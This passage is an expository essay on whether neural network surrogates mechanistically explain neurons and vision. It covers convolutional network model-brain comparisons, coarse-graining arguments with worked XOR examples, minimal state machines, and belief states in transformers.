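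The most disputed example is the deep *convolutional network*. Its first layer applies small filters across the whole image and then a fixed nonlinear function to the results, and each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. Researchers gave such networks roughly as many layers as the ventral pathway has areas and trained them to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The training data included no brain recordings, whereas the surrogate of the layer 5 cell was trained on the output of the compartmental model it was built to imitate.

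The researchers then fitted linear functions to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys from the network's layers. Layers near the top predicted IT best, intermediate layers predicted V4 best, and early layers matched V1. The early layers also developed Gabor-like filters, although nobody had built them in. This is better evidence of correspondence than a good fit alone, because the training rewarded only correct categories. However, the linear functions have many adjustable weights, which were fitted to the neurons.

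Cao and Yamins also use other animals to decide how accurate a model has to be. If one monkey's IT predicts another's imperfectly, a model only has to predict it equally well. Unpublished work put the correlation between animals' IT neurons at about 0.8, compared with 0.7 for the networks. From this, Cao and Yamins derive a corrected correlation of 0.93, or about 87% of the variance. But dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.875, or only about 77% of the variance, so the networks may fall further short than the paper suggests. Cao and Yamins take the shortfall seriously and expect that a complete model will probably need feedback connections, which these networks lack.

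Some very capable systems fail this standard. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* applies the same two conditions to language models as explanations of human language and concludes that current models do not meet both.

### The dispute over networks as models of vision

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) criticize the use of convolutional networks as models of vision. They argue that accurate predictions, averaged over many images, reveal little about mechanism. A digital clock, for example, can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, though the two work differently. Bowers and colleagues are especially worried about *confounds*, features that tend to occur together in the test images. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always agree, so a network that detects texture could predict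 neurons that respond to shape. When the two conflict, as in a cat-shaped figure with an elephant's skin, most people would call the figure a cat, whereas many networks would call it an elephant.

Bowers and colleagues describe experiments that created such a confound on purpose. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs to indicate their category, and trained a network that came to rely on the patches. They then compared the network with monkey IT using *representational similarity analysis*, which measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images and compares the pattern of differences across two systems. For some placements of the patches, the network resembled IT as closely as one trained on ordinary photographs did. In unpublished work, they found that linear predictions of IT neurons also improved sharply when the test images contained the patches.

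Other results make the networks' scores harder to interpret. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Scores also vary between datasets. On Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, one network ranked in the top 10 on one set of V1 data, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another set, with a score of 0.245.

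The criticism is compatible with 3M++. A texture-based network would fail to satisfy the diagram on images in which shape and texture disagree, even though it might seem to satisfy it on ordinary photographs. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the general principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. By that standard, researchers need to choose images on which a wrong model would probably fail.

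In one of the replies, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that the critics offer no better model that can take images as input. They also argue that psychologists' specially designed stimuli cover almost none of the images a visual system can receive, so explaining each effect separately will not produce a theory of vision. They propose turning the psychologists' findings into tests on Brain-Score. In the first such test, on how people perceive the shape of whole objects, some networks did as well as the variation in the human data allowed. In another reply in the same issue, Tal Golan and colleagues describe neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses. A network's failure refutes that network and can lead to a better one. For example, the discovery that networks rely on texture prompted training methods that favour shape.

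In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues respond that DiCarlo and colleagues never address the confounds. They note that the original study behind the new Brain-Score test found that several networks, including a transformer, failed to behave like people. They also say that a model can explain something about vision without accepting photographs as input.

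DiCarlo and colleagues' reply supports the claim that these networks predict more about vision, over a wider range of images, than any rival. Transform similarity requires more than that, because the best available model can still have the wrong parts. And if neural networks can express any mechanism, as Golan and colleagues argue, then the fact that a model is a neural network is no evidence that it has the brain's mechanism.

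Other evidence counts against the match between successive layers and successive areas. Bowers and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, which found a close resemblance only between early layers and V1, and only for familiar objects. In another study, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a translated version of recorded brain activity and checked whether the network could still classify the image. Colaço and colleagues report that activity from even the earlier visual areas worked only when put into a late layer. Even there, accuracy stayed above chance but fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to under 2% in another.

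### Measuring the transform class

Researchers cannot properly apply transform similarity until they know which functions link one animal's brain to another's. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, tried to identify these functions. They define the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than a second if it is a proper subset of the second. For example, one-to-one matching is stricter than the linear class because every one-to-one match is also a linear function.

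They began with simulated animals, in which they could record every unit. These were copies of a network that models the mouse visual cortex, trained from different random starting weights. Each layer computed weighted sums and passed them through the softplus function, $\sigma(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, with some added noise. In the middle layers, linear functions predicted one copy's outputs from another's only moderately well, which at first suggested that the copies had learned different things.

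But when the researchers compared the weighted sums *before* the curve, they found that the copies were almost linearly related at every layer. The curve pulled them apart, and the next layer's sums brought them together again, so the researchers called this the "zippering" effect. It suggests a better translation, which undoes the curve, applies a linear function and puts the curve back:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(W\sigma^{-1}(x)\big)$$

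Here $x$ is the list of outputs from one copy's layer, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction for the other copy, and $W$ is a table of fitted weights. This zippering transform predicted the outputs substantially better than a linear function. A flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns to make the same prediction, was not much better than the zippering transform. In a real neuron, the sum roughly corresponds to the input from other cells and the output to the firing rate, which is much easier to record than the input.

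Accuracy alone does not show that a transform class is strict enough. It should match the same layer in different copies while keeping different layers apart. Thobani and colleagues call this *specificity* and measure it with a silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For a given layer in a given copy, $a$ is its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies, and $b$ is its average dissimilarity to all the other layers. Suppose a good translation gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for a score of 0.75. If the translation is too strict, all the layers might look dissimilar, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$, for a score of only 0.22. If it is too loose, they might all look similar, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, for a score of 0.5.

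The simulated animals followed this pattern. *Soft matching*, which relaxes one-to-one matching to compare populations of different sizes, did worse than the zippering transform on both accuracy and specificity. The flexible seven-layer network was about as accurate as the zippering transform but less specific, because it also found matches between layers that do not correspond. The score is important here because neither the zippering class nor the linear class is a subset of the other, so the definition of strictness cannot rank them.

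The researchers then analyzed recordings from 31 mice, covering six brain areas and 118 visual stimuli. They did not know the exact curve that real neurons apply to their inputs, so they used an approximate version of the zippering transform. It again predicted responses best, followed by linear functions and then soft matching. The small number of stimuli limited all the scores, and the researchers treat the result as a hint that the inputs to neurons are linearly related across mice.

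Thobani and colleagues compared seven visual areas using brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. Linear functions were the most accurate and the most specific, and the approximate zippering transform came close. The researchers suggest that scans are too coarse to reveal the effect of the curve. A thousand images were also too few to train a flexible network for comparison, so a looser class of functions might still predict better.

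Their most practical result is that predicting in both directions can reveal differences between networks that predicting in one direction misses. Earlier researchers had built topographic networks, which place units with similar responses near one another, as the visual cortex does. Linear predictions from network to brain could not distinguish these from ordinary networks. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the networks' units from the brain scans, the topographic networks scored clearly higher. A fit from network to brain can give no weight to units that have no counterpart in the brain, but a fit in the other direction has to predict them. The researchers acknowledge that this second fit can also mislead. Recordings sample only some of the neurons, so a unit may seem to have no counterpart merely because nobody recorded it.

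Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting the brain accurately and identifying its mechanism. Their specificity score partly guarantees this, since it rises whenever a translation gets better at matching the same area in different subjects. The comparison between the zippering transform and the seven-layer network is more convincing, because the two were about equally accurate and the more constrained one separated the layers better. But the score measures only how well a translation distinguishes one area or layer from another. Bowers and colleagues raised the harder problem of distinguishing two mechanisms that could both produce V4's responses.

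## The coarse-graining argument

Cao and Yamins list the differences between the seven-layer network and the layer 5 cell it imitates, and argue that any description coarse enough to fit both would leave out so much that nobody could run it.

### The argument in steps

Cao and Yamins make the argument in a single paragraph. Its premises and conclusion are:

1. A surrogate explains its target mechanistically only if some description fits both of them, once each has lost some detail, and people can still run that description on new inputs. This is the core of 3M++.
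2. The network's parts do not match the cell's. Its seven layers are not seven physical subsystems connected in series, its units are not molecules or groups of molecules, and its weights have no physical meaning.
3. The network and the cell therefore agree only in a description that leaves out everything on which they differ, and even the finest such description is extremely coarse.
4. Nobody can run a description that coarse.
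5. So no description meets both requirements, and the network does not explain the cell, however well it predicts the cell's output.

A *coarse-graining* is a description that treats several distinct states or parts as one. For example, someone who records only whether a neuron fired in each millisecond treats all voltages below the threshold as the same. One coarse-graining is finer than another if it keeps every distinction the other keeps, and some more.

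The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but premise 3 needs the most support. Premise 2 compares layers with subsystems and units with molecules, whereas premise 3 covers every way of dropping detail. The network and the compartmental model each run on their own, but Cao and Yamins claim that the description the two models share does not.

Cao and Yamins also give a reason to expect this, by comparing the neuron to a computer chip. The circuits on a chip carry continuously varying voltages. As long as the chip runs below a safe speed, each circuit settles on a 0 or a 1, so engineers can describe it as a simple logic gate. Describing the full pattern of voltages with logic gates would take far more gates than the one the circuit implements. Similarly, a weighted sum passed through a simple curve is a fair description of how a whole neuron's firing rate depends on the rates of its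 inputs. Cao and Yamins think such sums are the wrong terms for describing the channels and voltages inside the cell, so a network built from them becomes complicated and no longer corresponds to the mechanism. They call the seven-layer network a "nonlinear regression method", useful for analysing data.

The comparison fits some of the evidence, since the network has about 10 million weights, whereas the makers of the simulated cell adjusted only 22 quantities to fit it to recordings. But *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reprints the *Neuron* paper, reports that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. Whether the network is the more complicated description therefore depends on how complexity is measured. Even a complicated description can match its target part by part, so the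 chip analogy gives a reason the match might fail but doesn't show that it does.

Cao and Yamins's other example is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and neural networks can predict the shape from the sequence. In a living organism, a molecular machine called the ribosome assembles the chain, which then folds because some shapes have lower energy than others. Cao and Yamins point out that nobody claims the network's layers represent the ribosome or the energies that guide folding. To match the network to the biology part by part, one would have to reduce the whole network to a single box that takes in a sequence and outputs a shape, and they say this box would no longer run.

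### A three-bit example

It is easier to see how all the internal structure can disappear in a system small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the target receives three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. It works in two steps, using the operation XOR ("exclusive or", written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same:

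$$s = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y = s \oplus x_3$$

After the first step the target holds only $s$ and $x_3$, and its output depends on nothing else. This pair is its middle state.

The surrogate has a single hidden layer with three units. The first, $h_1$, takes the value 1 when $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is at least 1, and is otherwise 0. The second, $h_2$, does the same when the sum is at least 2, and $h_3$ when it is 3. The output is

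$$y = h_1 - h_2 + h_3$$

For sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the surrogate agrees with the target on all eight possible inputs:

| Input $x_1x_2x_3$ | Target's middle state $(s, x_3)$ | Surrogate's hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
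| 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

A shared description of the middle stage has to give each input a label that anyone could work out from the target's middle state alone, and also from the surrogate's hidden state alone. If two inputs put the target in the same state, they must get the same label. The same goes for two inputs that put the surrogate in the same state. The inputs therefore fall into these groups:

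- by the target's middle state: {000, 110}, {001, 111}, {010, 100}, {011, 101}
- by the surrogate's hidden state: {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110}, {111}

The finest shared description comes from merging every pair of groups that overlap. The input 000 shares a target state with 110, which shares a hidden state with 011 and 101, so all four must have the same label. Likewise, 001 shares a hidden state with 010 and 100, and a target state with 111. Nothing connects these two sets of four, so two labels remain, one for inputs with an even number of 1s and one for inputs with an odd number. These labels are the same as the output, $y$, so the two systems have nothing in common between input and output.

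For this pair of systems, that proves no intermediate description exists. A more flexible translation between the systems would not help. The inputs 001 and 010 produce the same hidden state but different values of $s$, so no function can recover $s$ from the hidden units.

Even more structure is lost with more bits. A target that combines ten bits one after another has 512 possible middle states after its first step, and a surrogate that counts the 1s has 11 hidden states. Changing the first two bits from 00 to 11 leaves the target's middle state the same but raises the count by two. This links all the even counts together and all the odd counts together, so again only two labels remain.

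An approximate match can be misleading here. Suppose researchers fit a linear function from the three-bit surrogate's hidden units to $s$, as they do when comparing networks with brains. The best fit is $\tfrac{2}{3}(h_1 - h_3)$, which explains a third of the variance in $s$. Rounded to 0 or 1, it gives the right value for six of the eight inputs. In a brain recording, this might look like a partial correspondence. But combining the rounded value with $x_3$, as in the target's second step, gives the wrong output for 001 and 110. The surrogate gets both right, so it cannot be using an approximate $s$ to compute its output.

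### A deeper network that keeps the middle step

A different surrogate can share much more with the same target. In its three-unit first layer, $u_1$ is 1 when $x_1+x_2$ is at least 1, $u_2$ is 1 when $x_1+x_2$ is 2, and $u_3$ copies $x_3$. The difference $u_1-u_2$ equals $s$. In the second layer, $v_1$ is 1 when $u_1-u_2+u_3$ is at least 1, and $v_2$ is 1 when that sum is 2. The output, $v_1-v_2$, is correct for all eight inputs.

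The first layer has six possible states. The inputs 000 and 110 produce two different states, although the target does not distinguish them after its first step. The same is true of 001 and 111. Merging the two states in each pair leaves four groups, which are exactly the target's four middle states. The shared description consists of $s$ and $x_3$, and it can be run, because applying XOR to them gives the output of both systems. It omits only whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both 0 or both 1.

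This network has five hidden units and the counting network has three, yet the two are equally accurate. One cannot tell from accuracy or the number of hidden units which network is organised like the target.

A network can also match the target's depth without computing the same intermediate values. Consider a network that computes $x_2 \oplus x_3$ first and then combines the result with $x_1$. It has as many steps as the target and uses the same operation in each, but it groups the inputs as {000, 011}, {101, 110}, {001, 010} and {100, 111}. Merging these with the target's groups wherever they overlap again leaves only two groups, the inputs with even parity and those with odd parity. The two systems do take similar kinds of steps, since both combine two bits and then add the remaining one, but this similarity is not enough to predict one system's middle value from the other's.

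The counting network has a mechanism, but it is the wrong one for the XOR target. It would match well with a device that counted the 1s and then checked whether the total was odd, because the coarse-graining would then keep all four hidden states.

The counting network can skip $s$ because it receives all three bits at once. If the bits arrived one at a time and no device could reread earlier ones, every correct device would need to store at least $s$ after the second bit. The theory of minimal machines makes this kind of constraint precise. The seven-layer network has a similar advantage over the cell because it receives a stretch of past input all at once.

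### Is the shared level known for the neuron?

Cao and Yamins say what the finest shared description of the network and the cell would be like, but they don't report calculating it. The network might resemble the counting network, where nothing survives, or the deeper one, where much does. There are 64 ways to divide seven layers into blocks of neighbouring layers, from seven separate blocks to a single one, and Cao and Yamins discuss only these two extremes. One could also group units within a layer.

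The merging procedure cannot settle the question for the neuron. It worked for the three bits because different inputs often led to exactly the same middle state. The network's channels and the cell's voltages take continuous values, so two different patterns of input will almost never produce exactly the same values in either system. Nearly every group would contain a single input, and the two systems would appear to match almost perfectly.

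That match would be worthless, because the function translating between the two systems could be as complicated as the systems themselves. A meaningful calculation needs a transform class and a decision about how much error to accept. For a single neuron, the class would have to come from comparing one layer 5 cell with another, but Cao and Yamins don't propose one. Without it, the "finest shared description" of the network and the cell is not yet well defined, so they have not proved their conclusion, though it may still be right.

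Some of the best evidence that the network and the simulated cell work differently comes from an experiment in Beniaguev's thesis. The aim was to find where inputs should connect to the dendrites for the neuron to compute the XOR of two signals. Three hundred input fibres carried the two signals and a constant, and the signals changed at random every 50 milliseconds. Beniaguev kept the trained network's weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust only how strongly each fibre connected to each location. The network's predicted spikes soon matched the XOR of the signals. But when Beniaguev applied the same connections to the simulated cell, it also fired at times when it should have been silent and the network had predicted no spikes.

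At those times, the network correctly predicted a high voltage at the soma. The cell spikes because that voltage has risen far enough, but the network predicts spikes and voltage as separate outputs, and nothing forces them to agree. Beniaguev then penalised high predicted voltages during the silent periods. This seemed to reduce the unwanted spikes relative to the correct ones, but it did not eliminate them.

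Beniaguev suggests two possible causes. The network may be inaccurate for this kind of input, or the optimisation may have found *adversarial examples*, inputs that exploit a network's errors. In both cases, the network lacks a dependency that the cell has between the voltage and the spikes, two variables whose correspondence nobody disputes. This supports Cao and Yamins's claim that the parts do not match. It also limits their concession that the network is predictively adequate, since its accuracy broke down on inputs chosen by optimisation. The missing dependency does not prove that every shared description is empty, because a coarser one could treat the two variables as a joint output and leave out the dependency.

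Cao and Yamins make one small factual error in describing the convolutional network as fully connected. Beniaguev explains that the network convolves only over time and connects all-to-all across locations on the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues add that a network of this type is effectively fully connected if every layer after the first takes input from a single time point.

Because the network is convolutional in time, its rules stay the same from one moment to the next, as the cell's do. But any device with fixed parts has this property, and it adds no intermediate variable to the description that the network and the cell share. The mismatch with the dendritic tree comes from the network's all-to-all connections across locations, which Cao and Yamins describe correctly.

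### What "runnable" has to mean

In the three-bit example, the even-or-odd description can be written as a table with eight rows. Anyone can look up an input and read off the output, so in one sense the description can be run. The requirement that a description work on new inputs does not exclude this table, because the table already lists every possible input.

A complete table for the neuron would be too large to write down. The network receives 1,278 input channels over 153 milliseconds, and each channel either has a spike or does not in each millisecond. That makes $2^{195{,}534}$ possible patterns, a number with almost 59,000 digits. This obstacle is only practical, though, and the trained network is a compact approximation of the table.

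If the single box is only a label for something that turns inputs into outputs, nobody can run it, because it does not specify which output follows from which input. To run it, someone would have to fill it with either the network's layers or the cell's compartments, which are the details the two do not share. Cao and Yamins's argument works if the box is read this way.

Alternatively, the box might contain the complete function from inputs to outputs. It can then be run, and premise 4 is false. But the function has no internal variables, so a surrogate only has to match the inputs and outputs, which every accurate surrogate does. The network still fails to explain the cell, because the description they share contains no mechanism.

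The argument therefore needs a stronger requirement than the ability to produce outputs. A shared description should reach the output through at least one intermediate variable that both systems have. The description with $s$ and $x_3$ meets this requirement, and the even-or-odd description doesn't. Cao and Yamins seem to intend something like this, since they say that a runnable model captures enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. The stronger requirement makes the argument sound more reasonable, but it also makes a counterexample easier to find, because a critic would need only one good intermediate variable, not a match for every layer and unit.

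### A possible description by region

The first-layer filters that Beniaguev and colleagues display suggest where such a variable might be, since one favours the basal and oblique dendrites and another the apical tuft. Suppose that $B(t)$ summarises the input to the basal and oblique dendrites up to time $t$, and $T(t)$ summarises the input to the tuft over a longer period. The probability $p(t)$ of a spike might then be approximately

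$$p(t) = F\big(B(t),\, T(t)\big)$$

for some function $F$. This description is far coarser than 639 compartments or seven layers, but it is more than a box. It has two intermediate variables, and each has a plausible counterpart in the cell, where currents from the tuft's branches join before they travel down the trunk. If the description fitted both systems and predicted spikes well, Cao and Yamins's conclusion would be false.

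The coarse-graining argument would fit only if the later layers used the first layer's output entirely, or almost entirely, through $B$ and $T$, and if these two variables followed something measurable in the cell, such as the voltage in the hot zone. The three published filters do not establish either condition.

Filters also describe only how a network weights its inputs. Synapses on the tuft and on the basal dendrites have separate input channels, so training can weight them differently whether or not the later layers combine them as the cell does. In the three-bit example, the filters would distinguish the counting network, whose units all weight the three bits equally, from the deeper network, which separates $x_3$ from the other two. But they would also show a clear separation in the network that computes $x_2 \oplus x_3$ first, which shares nothing with the target. The filters are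 therefore a reason to look for a regional description, but only weak evidence that one exists.

Another difficulty is the sodium spike that travels back up the dendrite. The network has no feedback, so a description that fits both systems cannot include the spike's backward effect as a causal link and would have to predict well without it.

Beniaguev proposes a network with the cell's regions built into its structure. It would process apical, oblique and basal inputs separately, for example with three layers each, and then combine the results in three more layers. Finer versions could divide the dendritic tree into 6 or 12 clusters. Beniaguev expects such a network to be more compact and easier to interpret, because it would not have to learn the cell's shape from the data. The thesis describes this design but does not test it. Spieler and colleagues fitted the same simulated cell with a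 model that first sums its inputs along virtual branches and has only 8,104 trainable parameters.

These surrogates differ from the one that Cao and Yamins discuss. If one of them shared a regional description with the cell, that would refute the claim that no accurate network can share one, but the original seven-layer network might still not share one.

### Protein networks are not single boxes inside

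Researchers have learned more about how protein-folding networks work internally since Cao and Yamins wrote. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares three of them, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Each has a "trunk", a stack of processing blocks that builds up a representation of every pair of amino acids in the chain. The early blocks pass chemical information, such as electric charge, from the sequence into these pairwise representations. The late blocks encode the distances between amino acids in them, and the researchers could read out these distances with a linear function.

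The researchers also changed this information while the networks were running. Altering the representation of charge in the early blocks, or of distance in the late ones, made a network predict a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back on itself. They could also replace one network's pairwise information with another's at the same stage, after a linear translation. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces a circuit through the trunk of ESMFold and confirms its links with similar interventions in the running network.

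These three networks therefore share a two-stage description, and a linear function translates between them, as Cao and Yamins require for two animals' brains. This does not contradict their argument, because the target in their example is the biological process, and two networks can resemble each other without resembling a protein. But the networks' similarity suggests a possible description more detailed than a single box, in which charges affect distances and distances determine the shape. Real proteins also have charges and distances, and opposite charges in them attract.

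The main doubt is whether the trunk follows the order of events in real folding. A real chain passes through a series of partly folded shapes, but the trunk might reach the final distances by a route that no chain takes. Researchers could test this by comparing the distances encoded in successive blocks with the shapes that real chains adopt as they fold. Cao and Yamins's remark that nobody intended these networks as mechanistic models does not settle the matter, because Gabor-like filters appeared in convolutional networks without anyone building them in.

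### "None exists" and "none has been found"

Cao and Yamins distinguish between descriptions that nobody has found and descriptions that do not exist. The vision scientist David Marr separated the algorithm a system follows from its physical implementation. In discussing Marr, Cao and Yamins write that concise descriptions of real biological systems at the level of the algorithm may be missing because "they may not exist, given the nature of the system". They are less cautious about the network and the layer 5 cell, and treat the absence of a useful shared description as a fact.

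Whether the XOR target and the counting network match is a matter of fact, since anyone can check all eight inputs. Whether a network matches the neuron depends on how freely one may translate between the two systems. If there is no limit on the translation, some match almost always exists. If the limit is very strict, there will be no match, but two real layer 5 cells might not match each other either.

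The differences in wiring and memory, and the conflict between the network's two predictions, are fairly strong evidence against a detailed match but only weak evidence against a coarse description with two or three regions. The evidence supports the claim that nobody has yet found an intermediate description that fits both the network and the cell.

A fair test would start with compartmental models of several layer 5 cells. Researchers would look for the strictest functions that translate the state of one cell into the state of another, then try the same functions between the cells and the network, in both directions. Success at even one intermediate level would refute Cao and Yamins's conclusion about this network, while failure would support it only for the descriptions and functions they had tried.

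## What two systems with the same behaviour must share

Nobody has found an intermediate description that fits both the seven-layer network and the layer 5 cell. For some other kinds of system, mathematicians have proved that such a description always exists. If two machines process their input one step at a time and always respond alike, the same description fits what both retain from earlier input, however differently they are built. Perfect imitation therefore guarantees that two such machines have something in common. How far this result applies to the neuron depends on the conditions of the theorems.

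### The smallest machine

A *deterministic state machine* has a set of states, including one starting state. The current state and the latest input determine the next state, and each state has an output. Two input histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $w$, the machine gives the same output after $u$ followed by $w$ as after $v$ followed by $w$. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that the smallest machine with the same behaviour has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories, and that it is unique except for the names of its states.

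If a machine reaches the same state after history $u$ as after history $v$, it will respond identically to anything that follows, so the two histories are equivalent. Each state the machine can reach therefore belongs to exactly one class of equivalent histories. These classes depend only on inputs and outputs, so two machines that always respond alike have the same classes. We can then label each reachable state of either machine with a state of the same smallest machine.

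The labels stay correct as the machines run. If $\delta$ is the large machine's rule for moving to the next state, $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest machine's rule, and $h$ assigns the labels, then for every state $q$ and input $x$

$$h\big(\delta(q,x)\big) = \delta_{\min}\big(h(q),x\big)$$

This is a commuting diagram like the one in Cao and Yamins's scheme, and the shared description can be run because it is itself a machine.

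For example, one machine might track whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. Another counts the 1s modulo 4, going back to 0 after 3, and reports whether its count is even or odd. Here is how both respond to the sequence 110111:

| Input | (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter's state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity machine's state | even | odd | even | even | odd | even | odd |

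Labelling 0 and 2 "even" and 1 and 3 "odd" turns the counter's row into the parity machine's row at every step. The counter also distinguishes 0 from 2, but no future input can make that difference affect the output. This constraint did not apply to the three-bit networks because they received all their bits at once.

### Whole states, exact agreement

The theorem matches whole states, which need not correspond to individual parts of a system. Suppose an engineer stores the modulo-4 count in two bits, using 00, 01, 11 and 10 for 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that only one bit changes at each step. The parity of the count is the XOR of the two bits. If the four counts are equally common, neither bit alone carries any information about the parity, and no linear function of the two bits explains any of its variance. A researcher who looked for the parity one bit at a time, or with the linear functions that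 neuroscientists often use, would miss the shared description.

The theorem also requires the two machines to agree on every sequence. A machine could count 1s up to 1,000, ignore any more, and report whether its count is even or odd. It would agree with the parity machine on every sequence with up to 1,000 ones, but the smallest machine with its behaviour has 1,001 states instead of two. The even and odd labels still work within that range. An almost perfect test score is therefore compatible with a shared machine over the tested range, but doesn't guarantee one beyond it.

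Both limits make the theorem less relevant to the neuron. The seven-layer network carries forward only a record of recent input, so that record is its state in the theorem's sense. A function could translate the record into the cell's state, but it would have to compute everything the dendrites compute, and we would learn nothing from it about the seven layers.

The network also probably won't match the cell on every input sequence, because calcium left at the soma by earlier spikes can last longer than the network's input window. Two histories that differ only before that window put the network in the same state, even though they may leave the cell in different states.

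Even a model that agreed perfectly with the cell might not give a simpler description of it. Almost any small difference in the cell's voltages or channel states could change its response to some future input that brings it close to its threshold. Few states would then be equivalent, so the smallest machine that reproduces the cell's behaviour could be about as detailed as the cell itself.

### Causal states

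Real neurons are noisy, so the same input does not always produce the same output. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, developed a version of the smallest machine for random processes. They put two histories in the same *causal state* if both give the same probabilities for the entire future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{history } u) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{history } v)$$

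*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives the example of the "even process", a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number, it has to be 1. Two causal states are enough to predict this process as well as possible, but no fixed-length window of past symbols is, because a window filled with 1s does not show whether the length of the run so far is even or odd.

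Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that in any grouping of histories that predicts the future as well as the causal states do, each group lies inside a single causal state, apart from exceptions with zero total probability. Every optimal grouping therefore separates histories that belong to different causal states, though it may also draw distinctions that make no difference to the future. The causal states are the unique simplest optimal grouping.

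The proof requires optimal prediction of the whole future. A predictor that is optimal only for the next symbol may merge histories that give different probabilities for later symbols. The theory also assumes exact probabilities, discrete values and time steps, and statistics that do not change over time. Its original form covers only processes predicted from their own past, which excludes a neuron driven by other cells. Barnett and Crutchfield extended it to systems with inputs.

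Despite their name, causal states do not identify causes in Craver's sense. Shalizi and Crutchfield call their notion of causality purely phenomenological, since it depends only on how the past predicts the future. Two devices with different parts can have the same causal states.

### Belief states inside trained networks

Trained networks never predict perfectly, so it takes experiments to find out whether they contain anything like these states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small versions of the transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. They generated the training data with *hidden Markov models*, which move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol, or *token*, with each move.

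Someone who predicts the tokens can only infer the hidden state. The best inference is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, called the *belief state*. If $\eta$ is this list and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, then seeing $x$ changes the list to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

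One simple source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a one-half chance of being 0, but the belief states differ, and so do the best predictions for later tokens.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token from a source with three hidden states. They examined its *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position in the text that every layer reads and adds to. The source's belief states are points in a triangle that together form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear function of the 64 numbers in the final residual stream closely reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with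 which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A second source emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. No single layer represented all the belief states linearly, but the layers together did. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between their counterparts in the network, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. So the network kept information that matters only for predicting later tokens.

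The theory does not require that a linear function can recover the belief states. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing them linearly. The discovery that trained networks do represent them linearly is therefore separate from the theory, and it is useful to anyone comparing two systems with linear functions.

Networks with very different architectures can learn nearly the same states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. After training on the same sources, both had nearly the same arrangement of belief states, which untrained networks lacked.

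How a transformer reaches these states is another matter. Bayesian updating works through the tokens in order, but a transformer's *attention* step combines information from all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that in a one-layer transformer this step approximately computes

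$$\bar r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\big)$$

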